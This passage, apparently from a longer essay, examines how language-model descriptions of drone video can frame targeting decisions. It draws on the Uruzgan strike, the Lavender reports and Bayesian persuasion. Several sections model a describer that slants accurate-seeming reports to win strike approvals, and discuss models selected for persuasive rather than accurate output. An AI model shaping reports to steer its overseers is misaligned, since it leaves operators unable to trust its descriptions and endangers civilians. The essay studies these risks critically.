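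The result has replicated well, though the effect now looks smaller. In 2014 Klein and colleagues' Many Labs project repeated the experiment with more than 6,000 people in 36 samples and found an effect about half the original size. Professional training may not protect much against the effect. In a 1982 study by McNeil and colleagues, 84 percent of physicians preferred surgery for lung cancer when they read that 90 percent of patients survive the first month, but only half did when they read that 10 percent die in the first month.

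*Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) cites Tversky and Kahneman in warning that framing effects may undermine judgment in military decision support. The warning is reasonable, but Tversky and Kahneman's experiments gave people fixed options with stated odds, whereas an operator first has to work out what she is looking at. We can't use their results to estimate how many more strikes she would approve after reading "military-age males" in a description.

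Paying attention to a report's wording can also be reasonable. Sher and McKenzie argued in 2006 that people choose between equivalent phrases partly according to what they believe, so their choice carries information. If an experienced analyst writes "military-age males gathering", he is probably suspicious, and his suspicion may be useful evidence. A language model may produce the same words because they are common in the military reports it was trained on, or because its instructions contain them. An operator who reads the model's description as she would a colleague's could be responding to a suspicion that nobody had.

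### How models change the tone of what they summarise

*How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?* (Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues, 2025) measured how often a summary differs in tone from its source. Four language models summarised 1,000 news interviews and 1,000 Amazon reviews of electronics, and another model classified each source and summary as positive, negative or neutral. The tone changed in 22 to 26 percent of the interview summaries. For reviews, three of the models changed the tone about 15 percent of the time, and the fourth, Phi-3-mini, changed it 34.5 percent of the time.

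Most of these changes were to or from neutral. At most 4 percent of summaries showed a complete reversal between positive and negative. The changes had no consistent direction. Some neutral interviews became negative and a slightly larger number of negative ones became neutral, while the most common change in reviews was from positive to neutral. The models were small or old even in 2025, but the published version of the study, *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content*, covers five model families and gives a higher average, 26.42 percent.

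Positive or negative tone is a rough substitute for what an operator would need to know, which is whether a description makes a scene sound more or less threatening than it was. A classifier would probably label both "gathering" and "eating" as neutral and record no change, so the study doesn't show how often models distort a scene in this way.

The researchers also compared each summary with the beginning, middle and end of its source. They counted a summary as biased towards the beginning if it resembled the first third more closely than the middle third by a set margin. Between 4 and 8 percent of summaries met that test in the 2025 version, and 10.12 percent did in the published version. If a model showed the same bias when summarising a log of detections from the compound, it would give more weight to vans that arrived in minute two than to a family that crossed the yard later.

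The published study then had 70 people read either original product reviews or models' summaries of them, according to MediaPost's *Chatbot Reviews Are Biased*. ScienceBlog's *Chatbots Are Rewriting What You Think About the Products You Buy* reports that readers of the summaries said they would buy the product 84 percent of the time, and readers of the originals 52 percent. UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?* describes the summaries' readers as 32 percent more likely to buy, but the gap is 32 percentage points, which makes them about 60 percent more likely.

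This experiment is direct evidence that a model's rewriting can change decisions, but it exaggerates the usual effect because the researchers looked for extreme cases, such as clearly negative reviews that a model had turned into positive ones. The summaries also left out facts. In ScienceBlog's example, a summary of a headlamp review praised the lamp but dropped the complaints about its stiff headband and awkward charging port. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of tone from the effect of omission.

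Similarly, Quan and Shen found in *Soft Deception by Design* that AI summaries of hotel reviews were more positive than the reviews themselves, by an average of 0.23 and as much as 0.45 on their measure of sentiment. The gap was widest for lower-rated hotels and those with few reviews. Holtz, a discussant, called the result striking in *Information Disclosure and AI* but asked whether it would hold under other measures of sentiment. If it does, it suggests that a model's tone may be least reliable where the evidence is thin, as it often is when a drone has watched a compound for forty minutes.

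### The question put to the model

The wording of a question can shape the model's answer. An operator who asks "is there any sign of hostile activity?" will probably get a line about the possible rifle. If she asks "what are these people doing?", the answer will be about lunch. Both answers would be accurate, and a commander who later read only the answer would not know which question had prompted it.

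Goodman, Yi and Morgan described the same problem in medicine in a 2024 commentary, *AI-Generated Clinical Summaries Require More Than Accuracy*. They asked ChatGPT to summarise a hypothetical patient's earlier hospital admissions. The summaries differed in clinically meaningful ways depending on whether the request mentioned concern about a heart attack or pneumonia. A doctor who suspected pneumonia could therefore get a summary that seemed to confirm the suspicion even though every line matched the record. The commentary did not measure whether these differences changed doctors' choice of treatment.

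Human observers also look for what they are asked to find. In the best-documented drone strike on public record, the question was whether the people on the screen had weapons.

### The Uruzgan strike of February 2010

On 21 February 2010, American helicopters destroyed three vehicles full of civilians in Afghanistan's Uruzgan province, after a drone crew had watched them for more than three hours. Only humans described the video. The crew watched it in Nevada, and a team of analysts known as screeners watched it in Florida. The Los Angeles Times (2011) reported that a civilian contractor led the screeners. Major General Timothy McHale's investigation for the US Army filled about 2,000 pages, including 57 interviews and a transcript of the crew's conversation. *The Compliance Trap and the Protection of Civilians* (Holder, 2021) and *Under Afghan Skies (3)* (Geographical Imaginations) reconstruct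 the night from those documents.

At about 3 a.m. a US special forces team and 30 Afghan soldiers and police landed near the village of Khod to look for a Taliban bomb factory. Intercepted radio calls suggested that fighters were assembling to attack them. A gunship's crew then spotted vehicles a few miles to the north. Although nobody had confirmed a weapon, the team's air controller, who spoke to aircraft for the ground commander, answered that "those vehicles are bad" and that they would have to work on getting enough to justify engaging them.

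A Predator drone took over soon after 5 a.m. to find weapons. The screeners typed what they saw into a chat window in Nevada. The drone's pilot radioed reports to the controller, who passed them to the ground commander, and the reports changed along the way.

| Time | What the screeners typed | What the pilot told the controller |
|---|---|---|
| 05:36–05:38 | At least one child, then two children, near a vehicle | "Two possible children" |
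| 05:40–05:41 | A man helped a child into the back of a vehicle | "Potential use of human shields" |
| 07:10 | The vehicles seem to be leaving and are too far away to be flanking | Nothing about this assessment |

The crew had not seen the children themselves. The pilot later said that when the crew were unsure of a screener's report, they would pass it on as "a possible". But he had no authority to alter the screeners' reports, and he was less balanced at the time, complaining that they were quick to report children but not rifles. An intelligence sergeant later maintained that every sighting of children before the strike had been only "possible", although none of the messages he read into the record contained the word.

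Two hours later the pilot again reported two possible children, and the controller asked whether that meant teenagers or toddlers. A crew member guessed about twelve. The pilot radioed "potential adolescents", and the screeners agreed. The controller replied that someone of 12 or 13 with a weapon is just as dangerous. Holder points out that the exchange took about two minutes and that nothing in the scene changed during that time. Calling the children "adolescents" made them seem to deserve less protection.

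Other terms also became more threatening during the night. The vehicles became "technical trucks", a term for pick-ups with mounted weapons, and then a "convoy" after a third joined the first two. When they turned west, away from the team, the crew and the controller discussed whether they were "flanking" it, which made even driving away a sign of attack. The pilot told the controller that he couldn't yet distinguish flanking from leaving. He later defended the flanking theory as "the most conservative call" because it protected the troops on the ground, though one of McHale's investigators had always taken a conservative call to mean holding fire.

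Even the request for helicopters reached the crews without its qualification. The ground commander had asked for an "AirTIC", an informal precaution in case of a fight. The crews received a "TIC", meaning troops in contact with the enemy, and took off believing the team was about to be overrun.

Shortly after 8 a.m. a military lawyer at the special operations headquarters in Kandahar read the chat log, watched the video and asked how far the vehicles were from the team. He saw no sign of hostile intent, and the likely presence of children worried him. The headquarters decided to have the vehicles stopped and searched, but the ground commander did not know this. A colonel at Bagram had watched the same video and wanted a strike. He thought the vehicles were approaching the team, and he had missed an icon on the screen that showed their direction.

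At 08:46 two helicopters attacked the vehicles, which were between 15 and 21 km from the village, depending on the account. Observers reported women in the wreckage within six minutes and children within 25. The passengers were unarmed Hazaras, an ethnic group that the Taliban persecuted, and they had been travelling together for safety. The US military counted 15 or 16 dead, and local elders counted 23. According to Geographical Imaginations' *Under Afghan Skies (1)*, the US Army made 23 compensation payments to the families of the dead.

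McHale concluded that the crew's failure to pass on the screeners' assessments helped cause the strike, though he found no breach of the laws of war or the rules of engagement. The official summary, U.S. Forces Afghanistan's *U.S. releases Uruzgan investigation findings* (2010), adds that the drone crew ignored or downplayed information that the convoy was not an attacking force. Four officers received reprimands and two received lesser admonishments.

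Framing was only part of what went wrong. The crew and the screeners both mistakenly reported rifles that did not exist. The US Air Force (2010) also cited experience levels and decision-making, and the captain on night duty in Kandahar had been in his post for three weeks. Holder argues that the team and the crew had settled on a strike early and then looked for descriptions that would satisfy the rules. If so, their judgment shaped the wording at least as much as the reverse. But the ground commander still relied on other people's descriptions to know whether there were children in the vehicles.

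Uruzgan offers limited evidence about language models. It is one case, and Holder acknowledges that no comparable record exists to test it against. It shows that "child" can become "adolescent" in a chain of reports without anyone passing on something he knew to be false, but not that a language model would make the same change. A model doesn't hope for a strike, and software could have shown the commander the screeners' messages word for word. But the screeners noticed the flanking theory and objected twice, and a chain of models may include nobody who would object.

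### Whether a description can be neutral

McHale recommended that the military ban the term "military-age male", because it implies that all adult men are combatants. General Stanley McChrystal, who commanded the war in Afghanistan, agreed, over the objections of senior special forces officers. Later Army guidance warned that the word "flanking" can lead to unfounded assumptions about hostile intent. Both measures depend on more neutral words being available.

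One objection is that no description is neutral, because every report needs a purpose and a vocabulary. A frame of drone video contains thousands of facts, including the colour of the doors and the number of goats, and a report has to leave out nearly all of them. The choice of words also matters, since "man", "guest", "patient" and "fighter" might all fit the same person but reflect different concerns. Even "six people eating" leaves out that all six are men, which some operators would want to know.

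Military categories are particularly hard to apply from observation alone. Wilke (2017), in *Seeing and Unmaking Civilians in Afghanistan*, examines the 2009 NATO airstrike near Kunduz on people gathered around two stolen fuel trucks. Reports put the death toll between 50 and 179, including anywhere from zero to 113 civilians. Much of that range may come from not knowing who was there, but each investigator also had to decide who counted as a civilian. The software's standard name, "decision support system", has a similar problem. Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang (2024) point out in *AI in Military Decision Support Systems* that words such as "support" and "assist" imply that the system helps.

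Researchers who measure framing need some idea of what unframed text looks like. *Frame In, Frame Out* (2025), a test of framing in news summaries, relies on experts to label summaries as framed or not. It found raised levels of framing in model-written summaries even on science and public health, where readers expect neutrality. One of its unframed examples reports a study that found donkey, water buffalo and goat meat had been sold as burgers and sausages in South Africa. The sentence is plainly worded, but it lists donkey first, and listing goat first might have made it less alarming.

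Attempts to correct a model's tone run into the same difficulty. Alessa and colleagues tried one method that makes the model less likely to choose words with negative sentiment. That may be sensible for product reviews, but in a report on a compound where men really were loading rockets, it could soften a warning that ought to be alarming.

A description can be less slanted without being perfectly neutral, and fixed reporting formats leave less room for framing. A form for the compound might ask for the number of adults and children, what they are doing, what they are holding, which areas the camera couldn't see, and the times. The model would fill in "six adults, eating, one possible rifle, eastern third hidden". It could not begin with the rifle at one compound and the meal at the next, and a blank under "children" would at least prompt the operator to ask whether anyone had looked. The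 form would still have a frame, but officers and lawyers could argue about it in advance, which they can't do when the model picks a new frame for each free-text description.

U.S. Forces Afghanistan adopted part of this idea when it ordered standard terminology for high-stress operations. But soldiers at Uruzgan already had standard terms and formats. The rules of engagement defined "positive identification" as reasonable certainty that a proposed target is a legitimate military target. That night people mostly used it to mean that they had seen a weapon, which is a much weaker standard. The team also sent reports in a fixed format called SALT, for size, activity, location and time, which had no line for doubt or for the presence of children. Headquarters logged one of these reports at 05:36, and it gave a positive identification of 43 to 55 people carrying weapons.

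Banning a word doesn't guarantee that people will stop using it. The journalist Nick Turse found in 2013 that "military-age male" was still in use, according to Geographical Imaginations. A ban would be easier to enforce on a model, because software can block a phrase every time. Choosing which phrases to block is harder. An army could adapt Tversky and Kahneman's method by giving two groups of operators different accurate descriptions of the same video and comparing how many in each group approve a strike.

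## Whether the right to decide survives when a machine controls the information

Even when the wording of a description steers her judgment, an operator still holds the decision right, the recognised power to approve or refuse an action. A sceptic can reasonably ask what that right is worth when everything its holder knows about a target comes from a machine. The sceptic's argument runs as follows:

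1. A decision right has content only if its holder can refuse for reasons that track the facts.
2. The facts about the target reach the holder only through the description.
3. The holder neither sets how the model makes the description nor can check the result.
4. So the right is empty.

The operator's approval is "empty" if it adds no check on what is actually at the compound, so that a script that clicked "accept" on the same descriptions would do as well.

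Someone who can't check a thermometer still responds to the temperature if the thermometer works. Likewise, if a model reports civilians whenever they are present, the operator's refusals will follow the facts whether or not she can check the model. The sceptic's argument therefore needs a further claim, either that the descriptions are unreliable or that reliability isn't enough when the operator has no way of knowing about it. Published error rates support the first claim for some models in some conditions. The second is philosophical, and much of the disagreement is about it.

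### What it takes for a refusal to track the facts

The word "tracking" comes from an account of meaningful human control that the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven published in 2018. They built on a theory of moral responsibility by John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, who argued that people are responsible for an action only if whatever led them to it responds to reasons. An agoraphobic may see that someone in the street needs help and still be unable to leave the house. His phobia doesn't respond to the reason he recognises, so he isn't responsible for staying inside in the way another person would be.

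Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extended this idea from minds to equipment. They treat the software, the screen and the weapon as parts of the process by which a person acts, and ask whether the whole process responds to reasons. To make the test precise, they borrowed from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge. One of their examples is a method for detecting whether children are present at a target. The method tracks that fact when it would report children if there were any and would not report them if there were none.

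A true report can fail this test. "No civilians observed" may be correct about an empty compound, but if the model would have written the same thing with a family in the yard, the report does not track whether civilians are present. A high score on familiar cases doesn't show that a model passes the test either. The philosophers cite an image classifier that told wolves from huskies by the snow in the background, because most of its wolf pictures had snow. A model could similarly do well at finding command posts by looking for dish antennas, then mistake a clinic with a dish for a command post.

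The process also has to respond to human moral reasons. If the operator thinks the possible presence of a child is reason enough to hold fire, the software has to alert her when a child may be present. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven require that the system respond to such reasons "demonstrably and verifiably", though they accept that a probabilistic system can qualify if it is reliable enough for its purpose. On this account, an accurate but untested model would not be under meaningful human control, which supports the sceptic's view that reliability isn't enough.

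However, their account does not require the operator to do the verifying herself, or even require the reasons to be hers. The reasons may belong to designers, legislators or policy-makers. Veluwenkamp (2022), in *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control*, describes the purpose of the concept as avoiding responsibility gaps, in which no moral agent is responsible for what a system does. An army with well-tested software and strict rules might avoid such gaps even if the operator could never have changed the outcome. The army would then control its strikes, but the operator's right to refuse would still have no practical effect.

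A commander can refuse every strike in a town during a ceasefire, or refuse all strikes because she distrusts the software. These refusals are real and may save lives, but they don't depend on whether a particular building is a command post or a clinic. So the sceptic's opening claim, that a decision right must track the facts, is too strong for decision rights in general. It seems right for the approval of individual targets, because a person is asked about each one on the grounds that she might answer differently for different targets.

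An operator also has to be free to act on what she knows. In *Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem*, Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini (2026) point out that an operator who overrides the software expects to be blamed personally if she is wrong, while one who accepts a bad recommendation can blame the AI. Even an operator who can see the whole video may therefore find it hard to refuse a recommendation.

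### Formal and real authority

Many operators have sources of facts other than the model's description. The video may be one click away, and a lawyer or a drone crew may have watched it. But the description can become an operator's only source in practice without anyone intending it, and economists have a theory of how this happens.

Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. In their model, a superior can always overrule a subordinate, and she does so when she has learned the facts herself and prefers something else. When she hasn't learned them, her best choice is to approve his proposal, provided their aims are not too far apart, because an alternative picked blindly would probably be worse. He then has real authority without formal authority. Her approval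 is rational, so telling her to be more sceptical will not help unless she also gets more information.

How much she learns depends on what learning costs. Let E be the chance that she finds out the facts about one proposal for herself, and e the chance that the subordinate knows them. Let B be the value to her of the best choice, and α the fraction of B that she can expect from the choice he likes best. With m proposals to consider, she does best to investigate each one until

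(1 − αe)B = g′(mE)

where g′ is the cost of a little more investigation. The left side is what she gains by knowing the facts instead of approving blindly.

Suppose, for simplicity, that g′ rises in proportion to her total effort. If software improves so that αe goes from 0.5 to 0.9, the gain from looking and the attention she gives each target both fall to a fifth of what they were. If the software also produces ten times as many targets, her attention to each falls by another factor of ten. She now investigates each target a fiftieth as much as before, although her formal authority is unchanged. Aghion and Tirole also list urgency among the causes of this loss. They note that external thesis examiners who only get involved once the text is finished are usually forced to accept it.

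Their distinction between hard and soft information also applies here. The recipient can verify hard information immediately and without effort, whereas soft information is only a suggestion. "Command post, no civilians observed" is soft if it comes without the video. With forty minutes of video attached, it falls somewhere in between, because the recipient can verify it but only by taking the time to watch.

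Aghion and Tirole's theory doesn't fully fit software. Their subordinate has his own interests and works harder to find good proposals when his superior leaves him alone, which they see as the main benefit of giving up control. A model doesn't work harder when people stop checking it, so an army that lets real authority shift to software gains speed but not this benefit.

A superior can also give up some control and keep what matters to her. Aghion and Tirole distinguish rubber-stamping from a deliberate policy of overruling only in important matters. An operator could leave vehicle counts to the software and look for herself at every building where people might live. She would keep real authority over the question she cares about most, as long as the software didn't also decide which buildings might be inhabited.

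### Lavender and the check on one attribute

Press reports from Gaza describe reviewers who kept formal authority over decisions but had very little real authority. The system they used, Lavender, rated people rather than describing places, but the reviewers were in a similar position to operators who rely on model-generated descriptions, because they received a conclusion without the evidence.

*Lavender* (Abraham, 2024), an investigation for +972 Magazine and Local Call, relied on six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. They said that the Lavender software rated almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 by how likely they were to be militants. At its peak it marked 37,000 people as potential targets. About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred by hand and found that the software was right about a person's affiliation with Hamas 90 percent of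 the time. The army then approved its general use for alleged junior militants, without requiring anyone to examine the raw intelligence or ask why the software had marked someone.

One officer said he spent 20 seconds on each target and reviewed dozens a day. He checked only that the target was a man, and hearing the target's voice was enough for that. The armed groups have no women in their military wings, so a woman on the list meant a mistake. Approval still depended on an estimate of how many civilians the strike would kill, but he felt he had "zero added value as a human" in identifying the target.

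The check could catch only one kind of error, a woman marked as a militant. According to the same officer, most of Lavender's mistakes arose because a militant had given his phone to his son, an older brother or some other man, all of whom would pass the check. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 marked people are not militants, and that 80 of those 100 are men. The check removes the 20 women and leaves 80 errors among 980 people, so the error rate falls from 10 percent to 8.2 percent. In the philosophers' terms, the reviewers' refusals tracked whether the target was male, not whether he was a militant.

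The Israeli military (IDF) disputes this account. In a response to the Guardian, it denied using any AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or predicts whether a person is one. It called the system "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of confirmed operatives eligible for attack. IDF directives require analysts to examine each target independently and verify that it meets the legal definitions.

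Part of the conflict may be between rules and practice, since officers can spend 20 seconds on each target despite a directive to examine every one. The denial that any such AI system exists is harder to reconcile with the officers' account, and with a 2023 lecture that Abraham obtained, in which the head of an Israeli military data science centre described software that finds "dangerous people" by their likeness to known militants. The speaker also stressed that people make the final decisions.

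Outsiders can't settle the dispute. Meyer (2024), in *Israel’s reported use of AI in its Gaza war may explain thousands*, wrote that Fortune could not verify the officers' accounts. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, a commentary from the London defence think tank RUSI, says that nobody can fully verify them without access to the IDF's systems. Human Rights Watch's *Questions and Answers* (2024) reports that four digital tools the Israeli military used in Gaza relied on faulty data and inexact approximations, but this does not confirm how long anyone spent on a review.

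If the officers are right, the case supports the sceptic's conclusion but only part of the argument for it. The reviewers were able to check, but their superiors didn't require it and the pace left little time for it. People chose the sample, the cut-off and the 20-second routine. Amoroso and colleagues call the result a "procedural façade of control". A check on the target's sex meets none of the conditions they propose, which are that decision-makers should be in a position to assess whether what the software infers from its data is true, to form a considered judgement about its recommendations, and to foresee the likely effects of acting on them.

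### A describer with an aim

Suppose now that the operator cannot see the video but knows exactly how often the description is wrong. She is much better off than the Lavender reviewers, but somebody who controls the description can still steer her decision. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) shows how with the example of a prosecutor and a judge. The prosecutor wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. He chooses what investigation to run but must report its result honestly, and the judge knows how the investigation was designed.

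The same example works with a compound in place of the defendant. Suppose 300 of every 1,000 compounds like it are command posts. Before the operator reads a description, she puts the chance that this one is a command post at 30 percent. She strikes only if she thinks the chance is at least 50 percent, so without a description she would strike none of the 1,000. If the descriptions were perfectly accurate, she would strike the 300 command posts and no others.

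A describer that maximizes strikes can cause more than that. It labels all 300 command posts correctly and also applies the label to 300 of the other 700 sites. The label is then correct on half of the 600 reports that carry it, which just meets her standard. She strikes all 600, or 60 percent of the sites, though she knows that only 30 percent of the sites are command posts.

| Operator's standard | Command posts reported as such | Other sites reported as command posts | Sites struck |
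|---|---|---|---|
| Any standard, accurate describer | 300 | 0 | 300 |
| 50 percent, describer seeking strikes | 300 | 300 | 600 |
| 90 percent, describer seeking strikes | 300 | 33 | 333 |

The trick works because the decision is yes or no. No site without the label is a command post, so those reports lower her estimate from 30 percent to zero. The describer loses no approvals this way, since she would have refused at 30 percent anyway. The labelled reports raise her estimate just enough to change her answer.

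The descriptions do not increase the number of correct decisions the operator makes. With them, she is right in 700 of 1,000 cases, striking 300 command posts and sparing 400 other sites. She would also have been right in 700 cases if she had refused every strike without reading them. The descriptions contain real information, but the model arranges it so that it serves only the model's own aim.

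An operator who can't look at a single frame can still limit the harm by setting a strict standard, which counts against the sceptic's claim that her right is empty. If she requires 90 percent, the describer can mislabel only 1 in 21 of the other sites before she stops acting on the label. It then obtains about 333 strikes, and the number of mistaken ones falls from 300 to 33. In general, if the starting chance is p and the operator's standard is t, the describer can obtain strikes on a share p/t of the sites. Robertson, in a later model with a judge who dreads wrongful convictions, found that the prosecutor still gains from persuasion even when the dread is extreme, but only if the prosecutor doesn't underestimate it. In the example, a describer that mislabelled 300 sites would get no strikes from an operator who required 90 percent.

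Like Blackwell's theorem, this protection assumes that the reader knows how the describer works, a condition that Kamenica (2019) states in a review of the field. An operator who wrongly believes that "command post" is right 95 percent of the time will strike all 600 sites even if she requires 90 percent certainty, and half her strikes will be mistaken.

### The same tilt without an aim

A language model in a targeting system can produce the pattern in the table even though, unlike Kamenica and Gentzkow's describer, it presumably has no wish for strikes. The pattern requires only a rule that gives the label to every command post and to many other sites, and ordinary engineering can produce such a rule.

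Engineers who worry about missing a command post may lower the score at which the software applies the label. The software will then catch more command posts but also mislabel more clinics. Training data can have a similar effect. Suppose command posts made up half the training examples but make up only 30 percent of sites in the field. Even a model that learned its examples correctly will then give a score of 50 percent to a site whose features are equally common in command posts and other buildings, though the true chance is 30 percent.

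The aims people set can also bias a system's output. Abraham's sources said that on days with too few targets, the army attacked people with lower ratings while superiors shouted for more targets. A broader definition of a Hamas operative led the system to mark police and civil defence workers. Another source said the training data had already included civil defence workers as operatives, which made the system more likely to mark civilians who communicated in similar ways. In an earlier investigation that Amoroso and colleagues cite, an anonymous source from the targeting staff said superiors judged them by how many targets they generated. If these accounts are accurate, the organisation's aims affected what the software showed reviewers.

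An accidental bias in a model's reports is usually cruder than the prosecutor's deliberate one. Nobody has fitted it to the operator's standard of proof, so it may be too small to change her decisions or so large that she stops believing the reports. The fit might improve over time if developers kept whichever version produced the reports that operators accepted most often. This would select for persuasive descriptions, and developers might reject a version with fewer false reports in favor of one whose false reports operators tolerate. There is no public evidence that any armed force selects models this way, although Pentagon officials cite users' preferences when they compare models.

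These cases also complicate the claim that the person with the right to decide doesn't control how the model works. An operator at a screen usually doesn't, but her superiors can change the cut-off, the training examples and the questions. This gives them much of the real authority over what she approves, whether or not they realise it.

### The comparison with human staff

Commanders relied on other people's reports long before software wrote any. Aghion and Tirole observe that the president of a country really controls only a few of the executive branch's decisions, and that top executives often rubber-stamp what their divisions propose. Most people would still say that presidents and generals have held a meaningful right to decide for centuries, so anyone who argues that dependence on a model makes that right empty has to explain why a model is worse than a staff.

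Accountability is part of the answer. After the Uruzgan strike, four officers received reprimands, and a screener who types a false report knows it may end his career. Nobody can reprimand a model, and the people who chose it can answer for its general error rate, but they did not write the line about this compound. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven offer a partial remedy in a second condition they call tracing, under which a person can be responsible for an outcome because of an earlier choice. A drunk driver may be unable to avoid a crash but is responsible for having drunk before driving. Likewise, an officer who puts a model into service without finding out how often it misses civilians could be responsible for later strikes. Tracing gives investigators someone to question after a strike but doesn't help the operator while she is deciding.

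An operator can cross-examine a human analyst and put the same questions to a colleague who watched separately. People also speak up without being asked, as the Uruzgan screeners did about the flanking theory.

The most important difference may be that one model can repeat the same error in every report. In the earlier example, 100 of 1,000 sites hold civilians, and an observer has a 30 percent chance of missing them. If three analysts watch each video and their mistakes are independent, all three will miss the civilians at about 3 sites. Civilians would then be present at 0.3 percent of the sites where nobody reported any. If one model writes three reports on each site and misses the same people every time, the figure is still 3.2 percent, even though the three reports would look like three confirmations.

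Human errors are not fully independent either. The drone crew and the screeners at Uruzgan both reported rifles that did not exist, and analysts from the same school may share the same blind spots. Testers can also run a model on thousands of videos with known contents and count what it misses, which they could not do with a human staff. The count helps an operator only if someone tells her the result. Once engineers find a fault, they can correct it in every copy of the model at once.

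### When the model is more accurate than the operator

Defenders of these systems can go further and argue that a good model serves the operator's aims better than her own eyes would. If she wants to strike command posts and spare clinics, and the model tells them apart more reliably than she does, deferring to it helps her do both. A doctor doesn't lose the right to decide on a treatment by relying on a blood test. An officer quoted by Abraham made a similar argument for Lavender. He said he trusted a statistical method more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier, and that everyone there, including him, had lost people on 7 October.

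This objection shows that the sceptic's argument does not hold in every case. If an operator has good grounds for believing that the descriptions are accurate under present conditions, and she refuses when they report civilians, her reasons track the facts. Her right to decide is therefore not empty, even though she has checked nothing herself. She also still decides how much risk to civilians is too much, which accurate descriptions can't settle.

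A person who is less accurate than the model may still have something to add. Suppose half of 1,000 sites are command posts, the model classifies 95 percent of sites correctly, and the operator would classify 80 percent correctly from the video. The model correctly labels 475 command posts and mislabels 25 other sites as command posts. The "command post" label is therefore right 95 percent of the time, and an operator who requires 90 percent certainty would strike all 500 labeled sites based on the label alone.

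If she also watches the videos, and her errors are independent of the model's, she will disagree with 20 of the 25 wrong labels and 95 of the 475 right ones. The model is right in 83 percent of these disagreements, well short of her 90 percent standard, so she should refuse to strike those 115 sites. That spares 20 sites that are not command posts and gives up 95 that are. Her standard implies that a mistaken strike is nine times as bad as a missed target, which makes the exchange worthwhile. Her view is useful because she makes different mistakes, even though she makes four times as many as the model.

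Amoroso and colleagues stress that a system's average accuracy in statistical tests doesn't predict how it will behave on any one input, and they warn that models can make mistakes human perception would easily avoid. Lavender's reported 90 percent accuracy came from a sample taken before the army approved the system for general use. After the army lowered the cut-off, that figure no longer described what reviewers were approving.

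### Putting questions to the model

The operator can question a language model, which she couldn't do with earlier targeting software. She might ask whether anyone came through the rear gate after minute ten, or what else the building could be. This weakens the claim that she can't check a description, but the extent depends on what the model uses to answer.

When the operator asks why the model wrote "command post", its answer may still mention the dish and the vans, even if the model has only its own earlier line and the list of detections. She could at least check those claims against the video if she had it. If she doesn't, a fluent explanation may raise her confidence without giving her better grounds for it.

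If the model can go back to the video, a specific question may bring out something its one-line report left out. It may have detected the woman and the two children at minute twelve and dropped them to keep the report short. But if none of the frames it processed contains them, or if it mistook them for shadows, it will probably give the same wrong answer however the question is worded.

The operator also has to think of what to ask. At Uruzgan the controller asked whether the children were teenagers or toddlers only because someone had already reported children. An operator who reads "no civilians observed" has no such prompt. If she asks anyway, the same model that wrote the line answers her, so a second "no" only weakly confirms the first. She would learn more by asking about a video in which she knows a family crosses the yard. If the model still answers "no civilians", she has found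 that it can miss them, which she could not have learned by asking about the compound.

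## What law and military policy require the decision-maker to know

An operator who can approve a strike has a legal duty to check what she is striking. The main written source of that duty is Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. Article 57 requires those who plan or decide on an attack to "do everything feasible to verify" that the target is military. They must also take feasible precautions to limit harm to civilians, and must not attack if the expected harm would be excessive compared with the military advantage.

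The line "command post, no civilians observed" bears on both duties. "Command post" concerns whether anyone may attack the compound. If it is only a clinic, nobody may attack it, however few people are inside. "No civilians observed" concerns who else would die in an attack. If the compound is a command post and a family is in the yard, the operator has to weigh their lives against the value of the target, and she can't do that if the line leaves them out.

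Article 57 also requires an attacker to cancel an attack if it "becomes apparent" that the target is civilian or the harm would be excessive. The woman and two children are visible for four seconds of the video, but their presence will not become apparent to anyone unless someone watches it.

"Feasible" is a weaker standard than "possible". When Britain ratified the protocol in 1998, it declared that "feasible" means what is practicable given all the circumstances at the time, including military ones. Several other NATO members have made similar declarations.

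### The rule on doubt

Under Article 50, anyone who doubts whether a person is a civilian must treat that person as one. Article 52 has a similar rule for places that normally serve civilians, such as houses and schools. Both rules work only if someone who has to apply them knows about the doubt. In the earlier example, the detection model gave the dish a score of only 55 percent as a military antenna, and "clinic" ranked just behind "command post". Either fact could have triggered the presumption, but the line on the operator's screen includes neither.

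The treaty does not specify how much doubt triggers the presumption of civilian status. Britain's military manual applies the presumption only if substantial doubt remains after a commander has assessed the information from all available sources. An operator who has read only one line hasn't made that assessment, so her lack of doubt does little to show that the presumption doesn't apply. Article 50 also covers only people somebody has noticed. The 3.2 percent chance of unseen civilians in the earlier example falls under the duty to take precautions, and no treaty sets a percentage threshold for that duty either.

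### Which states have accepted these rules

More than 170 states are parties to the protocol, including Britain, France, Germany, Russia, China and Ukraine. The United States and Iran signed but never ratified it, and Israel and India have not joined. Türkiye has not joined either, as its delegate said in September 2026, according to an automatic UN transcript. The treaty therefore does not bind either side in the war between the United States and Iran, or Israel in Gaza.

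These states still have duties under customary law, which consists of practices that states generally follow because they regard them as legally required. A 2005 study by the International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes and interprets the laws of war, lists the duty to verify targets as customary. The United States criticised the study's methods but accepts a duty to take feasible precautions. The Pentagon's *Law of War Manual* once denied that customary law contained a presumption that people and objects are protected in cases of doubt. A July 2023 revision requires commanders to presume that they are protected unless the available information indicates otherwise.

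### The commander's information at the time

Courts judge an attacker on the information available before the attack. The best-known precedent concerns Lothar Rendulic, a German general who devastated northern Norway in 1944 because he expected a Soviet pursuit that never came. In 1948 an American tribunal at Nuremberg acquitted him on that charge because it judged the situation as it had appeared to him. But the tribunal excused a judgment made "after giving consideration to all the factors and existing possibilities", which doesn't describe the judgment of someone who didn't examine the available evidence.

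Later formulas refer more explicitly to the information available to the decision-maker. In 2003 the judges who tried Stanislav Galić, commander of the Bosnian Serb forces besieging Sarajevo, asked what a reasonably well-informed person would have expected when "making reasonable use of the information available". Britain's 1998 declaration refers to information from all sources that is "reasonably available" to commanders at the relevant time.

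### The video that nobody opened

Suppose the line about the compound links to the forty minutes of video. The operator approves the strike without opening the video, and the family dies. Was the video reasonably available to her?

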